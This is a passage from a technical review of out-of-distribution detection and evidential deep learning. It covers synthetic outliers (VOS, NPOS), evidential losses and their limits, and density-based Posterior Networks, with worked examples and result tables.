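Badly made outliers were much worse than none. Mixing ID objects lowered both detection and mAP, as one would expect from outliers that overlap with the ID data, and adding noise to ID features lowered detection alone. VOS came within 1.5 points of real outliers. But plain Gaussian noise in feature space had already achieved almost half of its gain over the detector without outliers, with no fitting at all. (Noise seems to work better as features than as images, where it did badly for Prior Networks.)

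The method also helped with driving scenes, where outliers are hard to collect. For a detector trained on the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, AUROC against MS-COCO objects rose from 77.5% with the energy score alone to 86.9%. On CIFAR-10 images, AUROC rose less, from 91.9% to 94.1% with WideResNet and from 94.5% to 95.3% with DenseNet. Accuracy hardly changed.

Feature-space outliers never pass through the earlier layers, so they cannot train those layers to detect properties that only unfamiliar images have. If a photograph of a moose produces the same features as a photograph of a horse, no outlier added after that point can help the model separate the two.

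### Doing without the Gaussian

Real features may not form Gaussian clusters, so *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian fit with distances between training examples. Its method, NPOS, rescales all feature vectors to length one and measures each example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It treats the examples with the largest distances as the edge of the ID data. NPOS then draws several candidates around each of these examples from a narrow Gaussian with variance σ² and keeps the candidate furthest from the training data. A small network learns to separate the kept candidates from ID features.

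The extra distance calculations cost little. Training on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, took 30.8 minutes, compared with 30.0 for VOS.

Results changed little with k between 100 and 500 or with moderate values of σ², but a very large σ² made detection worse. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the outliers overlapping with the ID data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses manufactured outliers while a model learns new classes over time, also warns that NPOS can produce points that lie among the training samples.

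Another side effect arises because NPOS places its outliers around training examples that are far from their neighbours. These examples are often just rare, such as X-rays of an uncommon disease that the training set does cover. A somewhat lower S would be reasonable for an evidential model there, since the training data offers little evidence. However, a fixed threshold could then reject most patients with that disease.

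### Outside data in a pretrained model

In the main NPOS experiments, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet images. CLIP had already been trained on a huge web collection to match images with their descriptions. The fine-tuning used no outlier training set, but CLIP may well have already seen many of the objects that later served as OOD inputs.

Their own comparison shows how much this matters. The table gives average AUROCs over four OOD test sets. VOS+ is VOS with the classification loss of NPOS, which pulls the features of each class closer together:

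| Method | ImageNet-100 (%) | ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 95.8 | 90.6 |
| Fine-tuned, maximum probability | 93.0 | 80.6 |
| Fine-tuned, nearest-neighbour distance | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| VOS | 95.7 | 90.9 |
| VOS+ | 96.8 | 91.2 |
| NPOS | 98.7 | 91.2 |

CLIP without fine-tuning was already about as good as VOS. The new sampling rule added about two points over VOS+ on ImageNet-100, but practically nothing on ImageNet-1K on this measure. NPOS wrongly accepted fewer OOD inputs there, with an FPR95 of 37.9% against 41.3%. With ordinary cross-entropy, NPOS fell to 95.8% on ImageNet-100, so the classification loss also matters.

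The method does not require CLIP. Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, and on CIFAR-100 the FPR95 of NPOS was 27.4 percentage points lower than that of VOS.

A text-to-image diffusion model brings in outside data even more directly. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description, until an image appears. A developer can describe objects outside the ID classes and use the generated images as outliers. If the model accepts points in a feature space in place of text, the developer can also sample an unlikely point and generate an image from it. A model like CLIP places descriptions and images in the same feature space, so the description can serve as the outlier without an image being generated.

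People can inspect rendered images and delete any that show an ID class, which is impossible with points in feature space. But each image takes many runs of a large network to generate, and a classifier may learn to recognise traces of the rendering instead of unfamiliar content. The choice of outliers also still depends on the person who writes the descriptions. If the list includes cups but no small animals, the keyboard and porcupine classifier will probably fail to flag hamsters, as it did when trained with real cups. A generator trained mostly on web photographs may not even produce plausible chest X-rays.

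### Choosing the generator's settings

Every method here replaces the choice of a dataset with a choice of settings:

| Method | What determines how close the outliers are | Dirichlet output tested |
|---|---|---|
| Joint GAN | the weight β | no |
| Generative evidential network | the balance between two discriminators, and the autoencoder | yes |
| VOS | how many of the sampled points it keeps | no |
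| NPOS | the variance σ² and the selection of edge examples | no |
| Diffusion or text | the descriptions or sampled points, and the model's training data | no |

Feature-space outliers are useful in fields with no outlier collection. A developer can make them from sensor readings as easily as from photographs, and doesn't have to damage a motor to get them. But the training data alone isn't enough to choose the right settings, and the VOS experiments show that the wrong settings can make detection worse than if the model had been trained without outliers.

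To choose settings without OOD examples, one can leave out one ID class, train on the rest and keep the settings that best detect the missing class. A hospital could do this with a known disease to prepare for unknown ones. However, the missing class comes from the same scanners and patients as the rest of the data, so the settings may still be wrong for images from a different machine.

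## Can a loss on ordinary training data be enough?

The simplest way to avoid outliers is to train only on labelled ID data and rely on the network to give unfamiliar inputs a low S. Sensoy and colleagues' 2018 evidential method does this, as do later methods that modify its loss. None of these losses has a term for inputs outside the training data, yet the resulting models often detect OOD images well.

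### The original evidential loss

Sensoy and colleagues' network outputs evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. Let y_k be one for the true class of a training example and zero for the others. The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. It has an exact formula:

L = Σ_k [(y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)]

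The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction and the second is the variance. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the variance is always smaller than the squared error for every class, so fitting the label takes priority over sharpening the Dirichlet. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessively high beliefs and made training less stable.

With this part alone, a network can give evidence to wrong classes as long as the true class gets more. For example, a large circular stroke is good evidence for the digit zero, but some sixes have one too. If such sixes are rare, reducing the evidence that the network draws from the stroke raises the loss on zeros by more than it lowers the loss on sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

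λ_t KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1)], with λ_t = min(1, t/10)

Here t is the training epoch, and α̃ is α with the true class's parameter set to one, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. Its weight grows over the first ten epochs, because a full penalty from the start could flatten the output for misclassified examples before the network has learned to classify them.

### One training example, step by step

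Take an image of class 1 out of three, for which the network outputs the evidence (3, 1, 0). Then α is (4, 2, 1), S is 7 and the mean is (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). The table gives the loss for this output and for three possible improvements, with the penalty at full weight:

| α | Squared error | Variance | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.622 |
| (14, 2, 1) | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
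| (4, 1, 1) | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.238 |
| (14, 1, 1) | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.037 |

Removing one unit of wrong evidence lowers the loss more than adding ten units of correct evidence. In the second epoch, when the penalty has only a fifth of its full weight, adding the correct evidence lowers the loss more, to 0.118, compared with 0.238 when the wrong evidence is removed. Training therefore favours finding evidence for the right class at first and removing evidence for the wrong ones later.

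For an image that the network misclassifies, having no evidence can give a lower loss. If the output for an image of class 1 is (2, 5, 1), the loss is 2.27, while the flat Dirichlet has a loss of 0.83. Sensoy and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for examples that the network cannot classify correctly.

However, the penalty also suppresses evidence for ambiguous inputs. If half of the inputs of some kind belong to class 1 and half to class 2, any evidence for either class is wrong for half of them. Minimising the average loss gives roughly (1.25, 1.25, 1), so S is 3.5 and vacuity is 0.86. An ambiguous input therefore gets almost the same output as an unfamiliar one, however many similar examples were in the training data. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes the KL term as a plain penalty on the network's outputs that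 can change both the scale of the evidence and the class probabilities. Its experiments therefore include versions with and without the term.

### Belief matching and other variants

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020) proposed belief matching, which combines the expected logarithmic loss with a penalty on all the evidence, including evidence for the true class. In the form that Shen and colleagues give, the loss is

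L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + λ KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)]

The original justification was approximate Bayesian inference, but this is the reverse Prior Network loss without outliers, with a target strength of ν = 1/λ. The difference from the original evidential loss shows up on a clear example as its correct evidence grows:

| α | Original evidential loss | Belief matching, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 1, 1) | 0.055 | 0.199 |
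| (101, 1, 1) | 0.0009 | 0.085 |
| (1001, 1, 1) | 0.00001 | 0.113 |

For a clear example, the original loss keeps falling as S grows, so S has no finite target and its final value depends on when training stops. The belief matching loss is lowest at S = 103. It has the same target for ambiguous inputs, so their ideal output is (51, 51, 1) rather than something close to the flat Dirichlet.

Fisher-EDL, by Deng and colleagues (2023), returns to the squared error but weights it by the Fisher information matrix of the output Dirichlet. This matrix measures how strongly the density responds to a small change in each parameter. For parameters (101, 1, 1), its diagonal entry is about 1.64 for each class without evidence and 0.0002 for the class with 100 units, so errors in the classes without evidence count far more. With this weighting, the ideal output no longer has a simple formula. Shen and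 colleagues acknowledge that the new target could be better than the fixed one, but Fisher-EDL did not stand out in their experiments.

Relaxed variants change the prior. Gao and colleagues explain that subjective logic divides the uncertainty mass among the classes according to their base rates. With equal base rates and a total prior weight W, the parameters are α_k = e_k + W/K. The original method fixes W at K, so the prior gets stronger as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes and 100 units of evidence, all for one class, that class gets a probability of 0.51 when W is 100 and 0.91 when W is 10. Relaxed variants tune W and drop the variance term from the loss.

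### Evidential regression

Amini and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of the same idea for models that predict a number instead of a class. Their network outputs a distribution over the mean and variance of the target, and they presented it as needing no OOD examples in training. Besides the predicted value, the network has three outputs, here called κ, a and b. The aleatoric variance is b / (a − 1). Dividing this by κ, which acts as a count of evidence, gives the epistemic variance.

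The likelihood part of the loss depends on b and κ only through b(1 + κ) / κ. With a = 2, the settings b = 1, κ = 1 and b = 1.8, κ = 9 therefore fit every observation equally well. Both give a total variance of 2, but the first splits it equally between aleatoric and epistemic variance, while the second makes 1.8 of it aleatoric and 0.2 epistemic. A further term penalises evidence on training examples with large errors, but it doesn't apply to inputs outside the training data.

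Shen and colleagues cite Meinert and colleagues (2023), who found that the best solution under the full loss is degenerate. This suggests that the method's good results come from how training proceeds rather than from the loss itself.

### Why do these models detect unfamiliar inputs?

The same puzzle is sharper for classification models, because their detection results are often strong. Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on upright digits, and its uncertainty rose once they had rotated a test digit by about 50 degrees. They also tested this network on letters, and a second network, trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, on the other five. Both networks gave predictions closer to maximum entropy than dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks did. The entropy comparisons cover only OOD inputs, so they do not show how well a threshold would separate OOD from ID inputs. Shen and colleagues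 measured this separation and found an AUROC of 97.5% for belief matching on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

But in their experiment with three clusters in the plane, belief matching did not distinguish the training region from the rest. The same loss was used on images, so something else must explain its success there. The main candidates are the network's architecture, the features it learns and the target strength.

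The architecture determines what the network does by default. If the last layer turns negative outputs into zero evidence, every input that gives only negative outputs gets the flat Dirichlet. The network therefore has a region of maximum uncertainty without having to learn one, although OOD inputs are not guaranteed to fall in it.

Two tests of equivalent losses show how much such details could matter. With mutual information as the score, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet was 80.6% for Corbière and 87.4% for Shen and colleagues, whose networks reduce each image to six features before the final layers. The two tests may also have differed in target strength and training settings, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

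A more general explanation is that a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles learns features that respond to fur, wheels and similar things. A house number contains few of these, so it tends to produce smaller logits and a lower S. In the plane, the inputs are just two coordinates, so the network has no comparable features to learn, and moving away from the data along a straight line eventually makes some logits larger.

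The best evidence for this explanation comes from ordinary classifiers, whose loss doesn't involve S. In the VOS experiments, the energy score (−ln S) gave an average AUROC above 90% for both CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without outliers. Learning to classify images can therefore produce a useful S without an evidential loss. The explanation also predicts failures when unfamiliar images share features with familiar ones or when the network has learned its classes poorly. Belief matching's AUROC against SVHN was only 71.5% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, which fits the second prediction, although the harder task may have affected training in other ways.

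Shen and colleagues tested the effect of target strength by training evidential models on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which corresponds to target strengths from 10 to 10,000. Average AUROC over four OOD test sets improved as target strength increased. The theory doesn't explain this, because the loss doesn't constrain the output outside the ID data at any target strength.

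A possible reason is that a larger target magnifies differences between features. With α_k = exp(z_k), a clear ID image needs a logit of 2.4 when ν is 10 and 9.2 when ν is 10,000. If an unfamiliar image activates the relevant features 80% as strongly, its logit is 1.9 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. The gap between the two images grows from 0.5 to 1.8, so random errors of a fixed size would hide it less often. This is a conjecture, since the errors may grow too.

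The experiment also counts against a common explanation, that the KL term makes the model uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the term as deliberately promoting high uncertainty at class boundaries and far from the training data. The calculation for ambiguous inputs supports the claim about boundaries for the original loss. But the term acts only on training examples, and in Shen and colleagues' tests a weaker pull towards the flat Dirichlet gave better detection. Learned features seem the most likely main cause, and a large target strength seems to make their effect easier to detect.

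### Measuring the distance from a familiar output

If nothing forces S to fall on unfamiliar inputs, a detector should perhaps not assume that it does. Corbière's KLoS score, which did well in his outlier experiments, instead compares the output with the prototype of the predicted class ŷ, which is that class's training target:

KLoS(x) = KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1 + ν e_ŷ)]

Besides an unusually low or high S, evidence divided between classes also raises the score.

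In the earlier linear example with three classes, S rose to about 405 outside the training data and mutual information wrongly fell. With ν = 20, a clear ID example has a target S of 23, so KLoS rises there:

| Output α | Input | Mutual information | KLoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (21, 1, 1) | clear ID example | 0.037 | 0 |
| (11, 11, 1) | ambiguous ID example | 0.040 | 12.1 |
| (403, 1, 1) | OOD, too much evidence | 0.002 | 4.0 |
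| (1, 1, 1) | OOD, no evidence | 0.265 | 24.6 |

KLoS gives both OOD outputs a higher score than the clear example. It also gives the ambiguous example a higher score than the OOD output with too much evidence, so it can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Corbière accepts this because he wants a single score for detecting both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. That suits a system that has to decide whether to trust a prediction, but not a developer deciding which inputs to label.

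When the prediction is wrong, KLoS measures the distance to the wrong prototype, so a confident mistake would get a score near zero. Corbière therefore trained a second network, KLoSNet, to estimate the distance to the true class's prototype. The true class is known for training examples, so this network can learn from ID data alone.

With a VGG-16 trained without outliers, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet was 80.6% for mutual information, 85.4% for KLoS and 86.6% for KLoSNet. Most of the gain therefore came from KLoS, a new formula applied to the same outputs, which means the evidential model already contained information about unfamiliarity that mutual information did not capture. KLoSNet still scored lower than Malinin and Gales's plain softmax classifier (88.7%), though the two were trained differently.

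### Training examples without evidence

A loss computed only on in-distribution data can also fail on the training data itself. Pandey and colleagues report that an evidential model with the original squared-error loss was only about 36% accurate on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax classifier. They attribute the problem to examples for which the network outputs no evidence.

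If the network's raw outputs o_k are (−2, −1, −3) and the last layer replaces negative values with zero, the evidence for every class is zero and α is (1, 1, 1). A small change to the outputs leaves the evidence at zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero and the example contributes nothing to training, whatever its label. The penalty on wrong evidence doesn't help, because there is no evidence to remove. Smoother functions for turning outputs into evidence reduce the problem, but their gradients also approach zero as the evidence does.

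Pandey and colleagues demonstrate this by training an evidential LeNet without dropout on four MNIST digits and comparing it with a softmax version. The evidential network learned two of the digits and then stopped at 50% accuracy, because examples of the other two had moved into the region of zero evidence.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is a new function for the evidence, e = exp(o) for o ≤ 0 and e = o + 1 for o > 0. It has a relatively large gradient at low evidence but doesn't grow exponentially at high evidence. The second is an additional loss term for the true class y:

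L_cor = −(K / S) o_y if o_y < 0, and 0 otherwise

Training treats the vacuity, K / S, as a weight. In the example above, the new function gives the evidence (0.14, 0.37, 0.05), so the vacuity is 0.84. If class 1 is correct, the new term pushes that class's raw output up with a gradient of size 0.84. The weight falls as evidence accumulates, and the term disappears once the output for the true class is positive. The complete loss adds this term to an evidential loss and the usual penalty on wrong evidence, and uses no OOD data.

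For detection, the model should output a flat Dirichlet only for unfamiliar inputs. If all OOD inputs and 40% of ID inputs have zero evidence, the ties limit AUROC to 80%. Moving the ID inputs out of the zero-evidence region raises this limit without training on outliers, provided the OOD inputs stay there.

In a test with five labelled images per CIFAR-100 class and SVHN as the OOD data, regularisation raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. This is a large improvement, but the few-shot models start from a large vision transformer pretrained on many images, so their features come from outside data, as CLIP's did in the experiments with manufactured outliers. The result shows that the new loss makes better use of good features. It is weaker evidence that the loss would help a network trained from scratch on a small ID dataset.

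### Does the uncertainty shrink as data accumulates?

A model that detects OOD inputs well may still not measure epistemic uncertainty, which should vanish on ID inputs in the limit of infinite data. Several papers argue that evidential models trained on ordinary labels cannot give uncertainty estimates that vanish in this way.

For belief matching and equivalent losses, the ideal output is α = 1 + νη(x), which does not depend on the number of examples. With three classes, Bayesian counting lowers vacuity from 0.03 after 100 observations to 0.0003 after 10,000, while the vacuity of an ideal evidential model with ν = 100 stays at 0.03.

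Shen and colleagues confirmed this in practice by training evidential models on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on test images improved, but average mutual information stayed almost constant.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is unreliable too. An input that always belongs to class 1 has no aleatoric uncertainty, but the usual measure, the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, is 0.47 for the ideal output with ν = 10 and 0.10 with ν = 100. This measure should describe the data, but it depends on ν, which the developer chose.

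Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raised the problem earlier. They studied how the output Dirichlet changes as the amount of data grows. Without a regulariser, the loss is lowest when the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point, so the predicted epistemic uncertainty is zero however little data the model has. They also argued that regularisation causes its own problems when it is too strong or too weak.

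Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the claim about weak regularisation no longer holds. But their theorem strengthens the other claim by showing that, for any fixed λ above zero, the Dirichlet never shrinks to a point, even with infinite data.

In a second paper (2023), Bengs and colleagues asked whether a better loss could solve the problem. They concluded that essentially no loss on observed labels rewards a model for predicting the correct distribution over class probabilities. For example, suppose the class probabilities are always (0.5, 0.5) in one situation, and are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chance, in another. If each draw of the probabilities produces only one label, both situations give class 1 half of the time, so the labels can't distinguish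 them.

Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers only losses that are averages over labels. It doesn't rule out training a model to match a distribution constructed in another way, for example from the predictions of many networks. Evidential models in general could therefore be trained this way, but the reply does not justify belief matching, whose target has no comparable meaning.

Jürgens and colleagues (2024) imagine drawing many new training sets of N examples and training an ordinary model on each. They define the epistemic uncertainty that an evidential model should reproduce as the spread of these models' predictions for the same input.

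For an input with two equally likely classes, a model that counts labels among n similar examples has a standard deviation of 0.05 for n = 100 and 0.005 for n = 10,000. The ideal evidential output with ν = 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.05 in both cases, so it is right only when there are roughly 100 similar examples.

The model can still be a good detector, since learned features can give OOD inputs higher scores than ID inputs, whatever those scores mean. Shen and colleagues therefore consider evidential models usable as efficient OOD detectors but warn against relying on them to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

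A hospital might plan to label X-rays until the model's mutual information on typical images falls below 0.005. With three classes and ν = 100, an ideal model stays at 0.008 on clear images, so the hospital would never stop labelling. With ν = 1,000, the model would meet the target regardless of how many X-rays the hospital had labelled. Mutual information also can't be used to tell which of two models had more training data, since a developer can lower it just by raising ν.

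Making ν proportional to the size of the training set would solve only part of this. S would then grow with the dataset, but its target would be the same for a common condition with 10,000 X-rays as for a rare one with ten. For S to reflect the evidence for a particular input, the model also needs an estimate of how common similar inputs are in the training data.

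## Can a density estimate take the place of outliers?

An evidential model could keep S low on unfamiliar inputs by estimating the density of the training data around an input and using that density as its evidence. Charpentier and colleagues' Posterior Network (2020) works this way. It trains on ID data alone because they believe outlier sets cannot work even in principle.

### How the Posterior Network works

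An encoder first compresses an input x into a short latent code u, which has six numbers by default. The model then evaluates one normalising flow per class at u. A normalising flow reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through a series of learned, invertible transformations. The stretching at each step is easy to calculate, so a flow gives an exact density at any point, and this density always integrates to one.

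Let N_k be the number of training examples in class k and p(u | k) the density that the flow for class k gives at u. The model's output is

α_k(x) = 1 + N_k p(u | k)

The 1 is the flat prior and the rest is the evidence. Adding up the classes gives

S(x) = K + N p(u)

where N is the size of the training set and p(u) is the overall density of training codes at u.

Suppose there are three classes with 5,000 training examples each. A density of 0.01 then gives 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 units of evidence, and a density of 0.000001 gives 0.005 units:

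| Input | Density under each class | α | S | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar, clearly class 1 | 0.01, 0.000001, 0.000001 | (51, 1.005, 1.005) | 53.01 | 0.06 |
| familiar, class 1 or 2 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.000001 | (26, 26, 1.005) | 53.01 | 0.06 |
| unfamiliar | 0.000001 for all three | (1.005, 1.005, 1.005) | 3.015 | 0.995 |

The ideal Prior Network's S depends on the ratio between the densities of ID data and outliers, so an input that is rare in both can still get a high S. With a density estimate, only the density of the ID data matters. An input a thousand times rarer than the familiar one in the table has 0.05 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.98.

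Estimating the density of the raw pixels would need no encoder, but it works badly. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that Glow, a large normalising flow for images, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers. A latent code has far fewer dimensions than the pixels, and training on class labels makes it encode features that matter for the task.

### A limited budget of evidence

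Each flow integrates to one, so the total evidence for class k over the latent space is N_k. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. With three classes of 5,000 examples each, the budget is 15,000 units, and assigning more evidence to one region leaves less for the others.

If the flow for class 1 places 95% of its density where the training codes of that class lie, 250 units of evidence remain for the rest of the space. Spread evenly over a region with a volume of one million, they amount to 0.00025 units at each point. A Prior Network has no such limit and could output an S of 103 for every possible input. The limit does not determine where the remaining 250 units go, so a flow could still leave too much density in some empty area. But the training loss pushes the model to place evidence on the training examples, which leaves less for the rest of the space.

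S can still ignore the amount of data, so this evidence is not a true count of similar training examples. With a fixed encoder and fixed densities, ten times as many training examples would give ten times the evidence. But the encoder trains together with the flows, using a loss that equals the belief matching loss up to a constant. Charpentier and colleagues set its penalty weight λ to 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a target strength of 100,000. For the example with three classes, the loss is therefore lowest at S = 100,003, whatever the size of the training set.

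The network can move towards this target by packing the codes more tightly. If the encoder halves all distances in a six-dimensional latent space, the density at each code rises by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and 50 units of evidence become 3,200. Charpentier and colleagues apply batch normalisation to the codes, which makes it harder to shrink all distances at once, but each class's cluster can still contract. Although the budget ensures that evidence is scarce away from the training codes, 50 units of evidence need not correspond to 50 examples.

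### What the experiments found

Charpentier and colleagues compared the Posterior Network with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, among other methods. Besides the motor data from Sensorless Drive, they used Segment, a small dataset with 18 numerical features that describe patches of outdoor images. They left the class "sky" out of training and used it as the OOD data. The score for the Posterior Network is S, and the score for the ensemble is the variance of its predictions. The figures are AUC-PR:

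| ID data | OOD data | Ensemble (%) | Posterior Network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | left-out class | 58.1 | 98.1 |
| Sensorless Drive | two left-out classes | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 96.5 | 94.6 |
| MNIST | KMNIST, unscaled | 42.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, unscaled | 24.4 | 92.1 |

The Posterior Network was much better on tabular data and on unscaled images, whose pixel values are far outside the normal range. The gain on unscaled images has less practical value, since a simple check of the pixel range would also catch them. On ordinary images, the network was about as good as the ensemble, which is still useful because the network needs one forward pass instead of ten.

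Ablations on Sensorless Drive show that the density matters most. Without the flows that estimate it, AUC-PR fell from 88.7% to 31.2%, but accuracy also fell from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the encoder had not learned the task properly. With the flows and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, AUC-PR was 82.6%. The flows are small, with about 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million for a VGG-16 encoder. Mixtures of Gaussians also worked as density estimates but were less stable in training.

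### The reviewers' objections

Charpentier and colleagues published the method at the NeurIPS conference, where reviewers liked the idea but criticised the evaluation. One objected to the uncertainty scores because earlier work on Prior Networks and ensembles had used mutual information. Another thought it unfair to compare S with the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The use of AUC-PR instead of AUROC also made the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

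In the appendix to their paper, Charpentier and colleagues found that mutual information and variance gave nearly the same results on MNIST. Against KMNIST, for example, the ensemble scored 97.4% with mutual information and 97.2% with variance. The choice of score mattered more on CIFAR-10. With maximum probability as the score, the ensemble reached 80.1% against SVHN, ahead of the Posterior Network with either score.

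The reviewers' second complaint concerned the baselines. The Prior Networks had trained on uniform noise and did far worse than in their own papers, and no model in the main CIFAR-10 comparison exceeded 85% accuracy, although VGG-16 can reach 92–93%. In a further test with the standard split of CIFAR-10, which has more training images, Charpentier and colleagues gave the Prior Network CIFAR-100 as its outlier set:

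| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC-PR, SVHN (%) | AUC-PR, SVHN unscaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, noise | 60.1 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| Prior Network, CIFAR-100 | 88.2 | 73.4 | 50.3 |
| Posterior Network | 90.1 | 75.6 | 92.1 |

Training the Prior Network on a sensible outlier set reduced the Posterior Network's lead on SVHN from 20 points to about 2, which is within the error of the Prior Network's result. Most of the original lead therefore came from the poor choice of outliers. The Posterior Network still matches the Prior Network without using any outliers, but this is a smaller achievement than the original comparison suggested.

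One reviewer also asked whether a dataset like ImageNet would need 1,000 flows, and the meta-reviewer told Charpentier and colleagues to discuss how the method scales with the number of classes. At 80 parameters each, 1,000 flows would need little memory. A harder problem is that each flow learns from the examples of a single class, and when there are many classes, some classes may have very few examples.

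### One density for all classes

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced the separate flows with a single one. The new model divides the work between two parts that both read the latent code. A linear layer with a softmax gives the class probabilities χ_k, and the flow gives the total evidence n:

α_k(x) = 1 + n(x) χ_k(x), with n(x) = B p(u)

B is the certainty budget. If n is 50 and the class probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), then α is (50, 1.5, 1.5) and its sum S is 53. A class with few examples no longer needs its own density. The same scheme also works for models that predict a quantity or a count instead of a class.

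Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues also changed the budget, scaling it with the number of latent dimensions instead of setting it to the number of training examples, because this helped the density cover larger volumes. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian at its centre is (2π)^(−H/2) in H dimensions, which is 0.004 for H = 6 and 0.0000004 for H = 16. With a budget of 15,000, even an input at the centre would get only 60 units of evidence in 6 dimensions and 0.006 in 16. A larger budget corrects this, but the evidence is then no longer even nominally a count of examples. The same effect may explain why the original Posterior Network got worse with 32 latent dimensions.

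The paper also proves that the evidence vanishes far from the data. For almost any input x, the density of the code of δx goes to zero as δ grows, provided that the encoder uses rectified linear units, the density has bounded derivatives, and the rows of the encoder's weight matrices in each linear region are independent. This rules out the earlier failure in which S grew without limit along a straight line out of the data.

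The theorem guarantees little for ordinary images, because it is proved for inputs whose distance grows to infinity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no 32 by 32 pixel image can be further than about 55 units from a completely black one. The theorem is relevant to unscaled images and to sensor readings without a fixed range.

Measured by AUC-PR, the two density models did about equally well on images when trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by their evidence. The Natural Posterior Network reached 77.8% against SVHN and 76.9% against CelebA, a collection of face photographs, while the original Posterior Network reached 79.2% and 75.8%. On the left-out classes of Sensorless Drive, the Natural Posterior Network, which uses a single density, was clearly worse, at 79.5% against 92.6%. A Prior Network with SVHN as its outlier set reached 99.9% on SVHN but only 59.6% on CelebA, so the density models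 were better at detecting a kind of image missing from its outlier set.

### When an unfamiliar input gets a familiar code

The density guarantees apply to the latent code, not to the input. If the encoder maps an OOD input to a point where many training codes lie, the flow correctly assigns that point a high density, and the model outputs a high S. In the three-class example, an unfamiliar image whose code has a density of 0.01 under class 1 gets α = (51, 1.005, 1.005), the same as a familiar image of that class. This failure is called feature collapse, and neither a better density estimate nor outliers made in feature space can undo it.

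Some collapse is unavoidable because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and the default code has only six, so a great many different images must share each code. This becomes a problem when OOD images share codes with ID images. Training does little to prevent that, because the loss rewards the encoder only for keeping whatever separates the known classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a model that classifies objects by shape. If its latent space contains no information about colour, the model will probably not detect a change of colour. They consider it reasonable for the definition of OOD to depend on the task.

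That defence works for colour, which the shape classifier can safely ignore. It is less convincing for a new kind of object. A network that separates horses from cars may need to detect only legs and wheels, in which case it would give a photograph of a moose the code of a horse. It would then wrongly predict "horse", and the high S would hide the error. A reviewer of the original paper raised the same concern and was not satisfied with the authors' reply.

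Shen and colleagues found this failure in practice. A density estimate had helped on their artificial two-dimensional data, but the Posterior Network mapped high-dimensional OOD inputs to the same region of the latent space as ID data. They conclude that density models may do badly even with a moderate number of dimensions. On images, neither of the Posterior Networks they compared had a clear advantage over belief matching, which has no density estimate. Feature collapse would also explain why the method did so well on tabular data, since compressing 18 or 49 features into six numbers discards much less information than compressing an image.

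### Encoders that keep more information

One remedy is to restrict the encoder so that inputs that are far apart get codes that are far apart. The usual method is spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The layer then cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

This alone does not prevent collapse, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point also satisfies the condition. Preventing collapse requires a lower limit on distances, which residual layers can provide. A residual layer computes f(x) = x + g(x). If g reduces every distance by at least half, then

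0.5 ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ 1.5 ‖x − x′‖

so two different inputs can never get the same output. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. It is also lost wherever the network reduces the number of dimensions. And distance between pixels is a poor measure of content, because shifting a photograph of a horse slightly to one side can change more pixel values than replacing its head with that of a moose.

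Another approach is to add a reconstruction term to the loss. As in an autoencoder, a decoder is trained to rebuild the input from its code, and the term is the squared error of the result. The shape classifier would then have to keep colour in its code, because the decoder could not otherwise reproduce it. However, the code needs more dimensions, which makes the density harder to estimate, and the encoder uses some of its capacity on details such as the exact texture of the background. Neither version of the Posterior Network includes such a term.

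### Density-aware evidential learning

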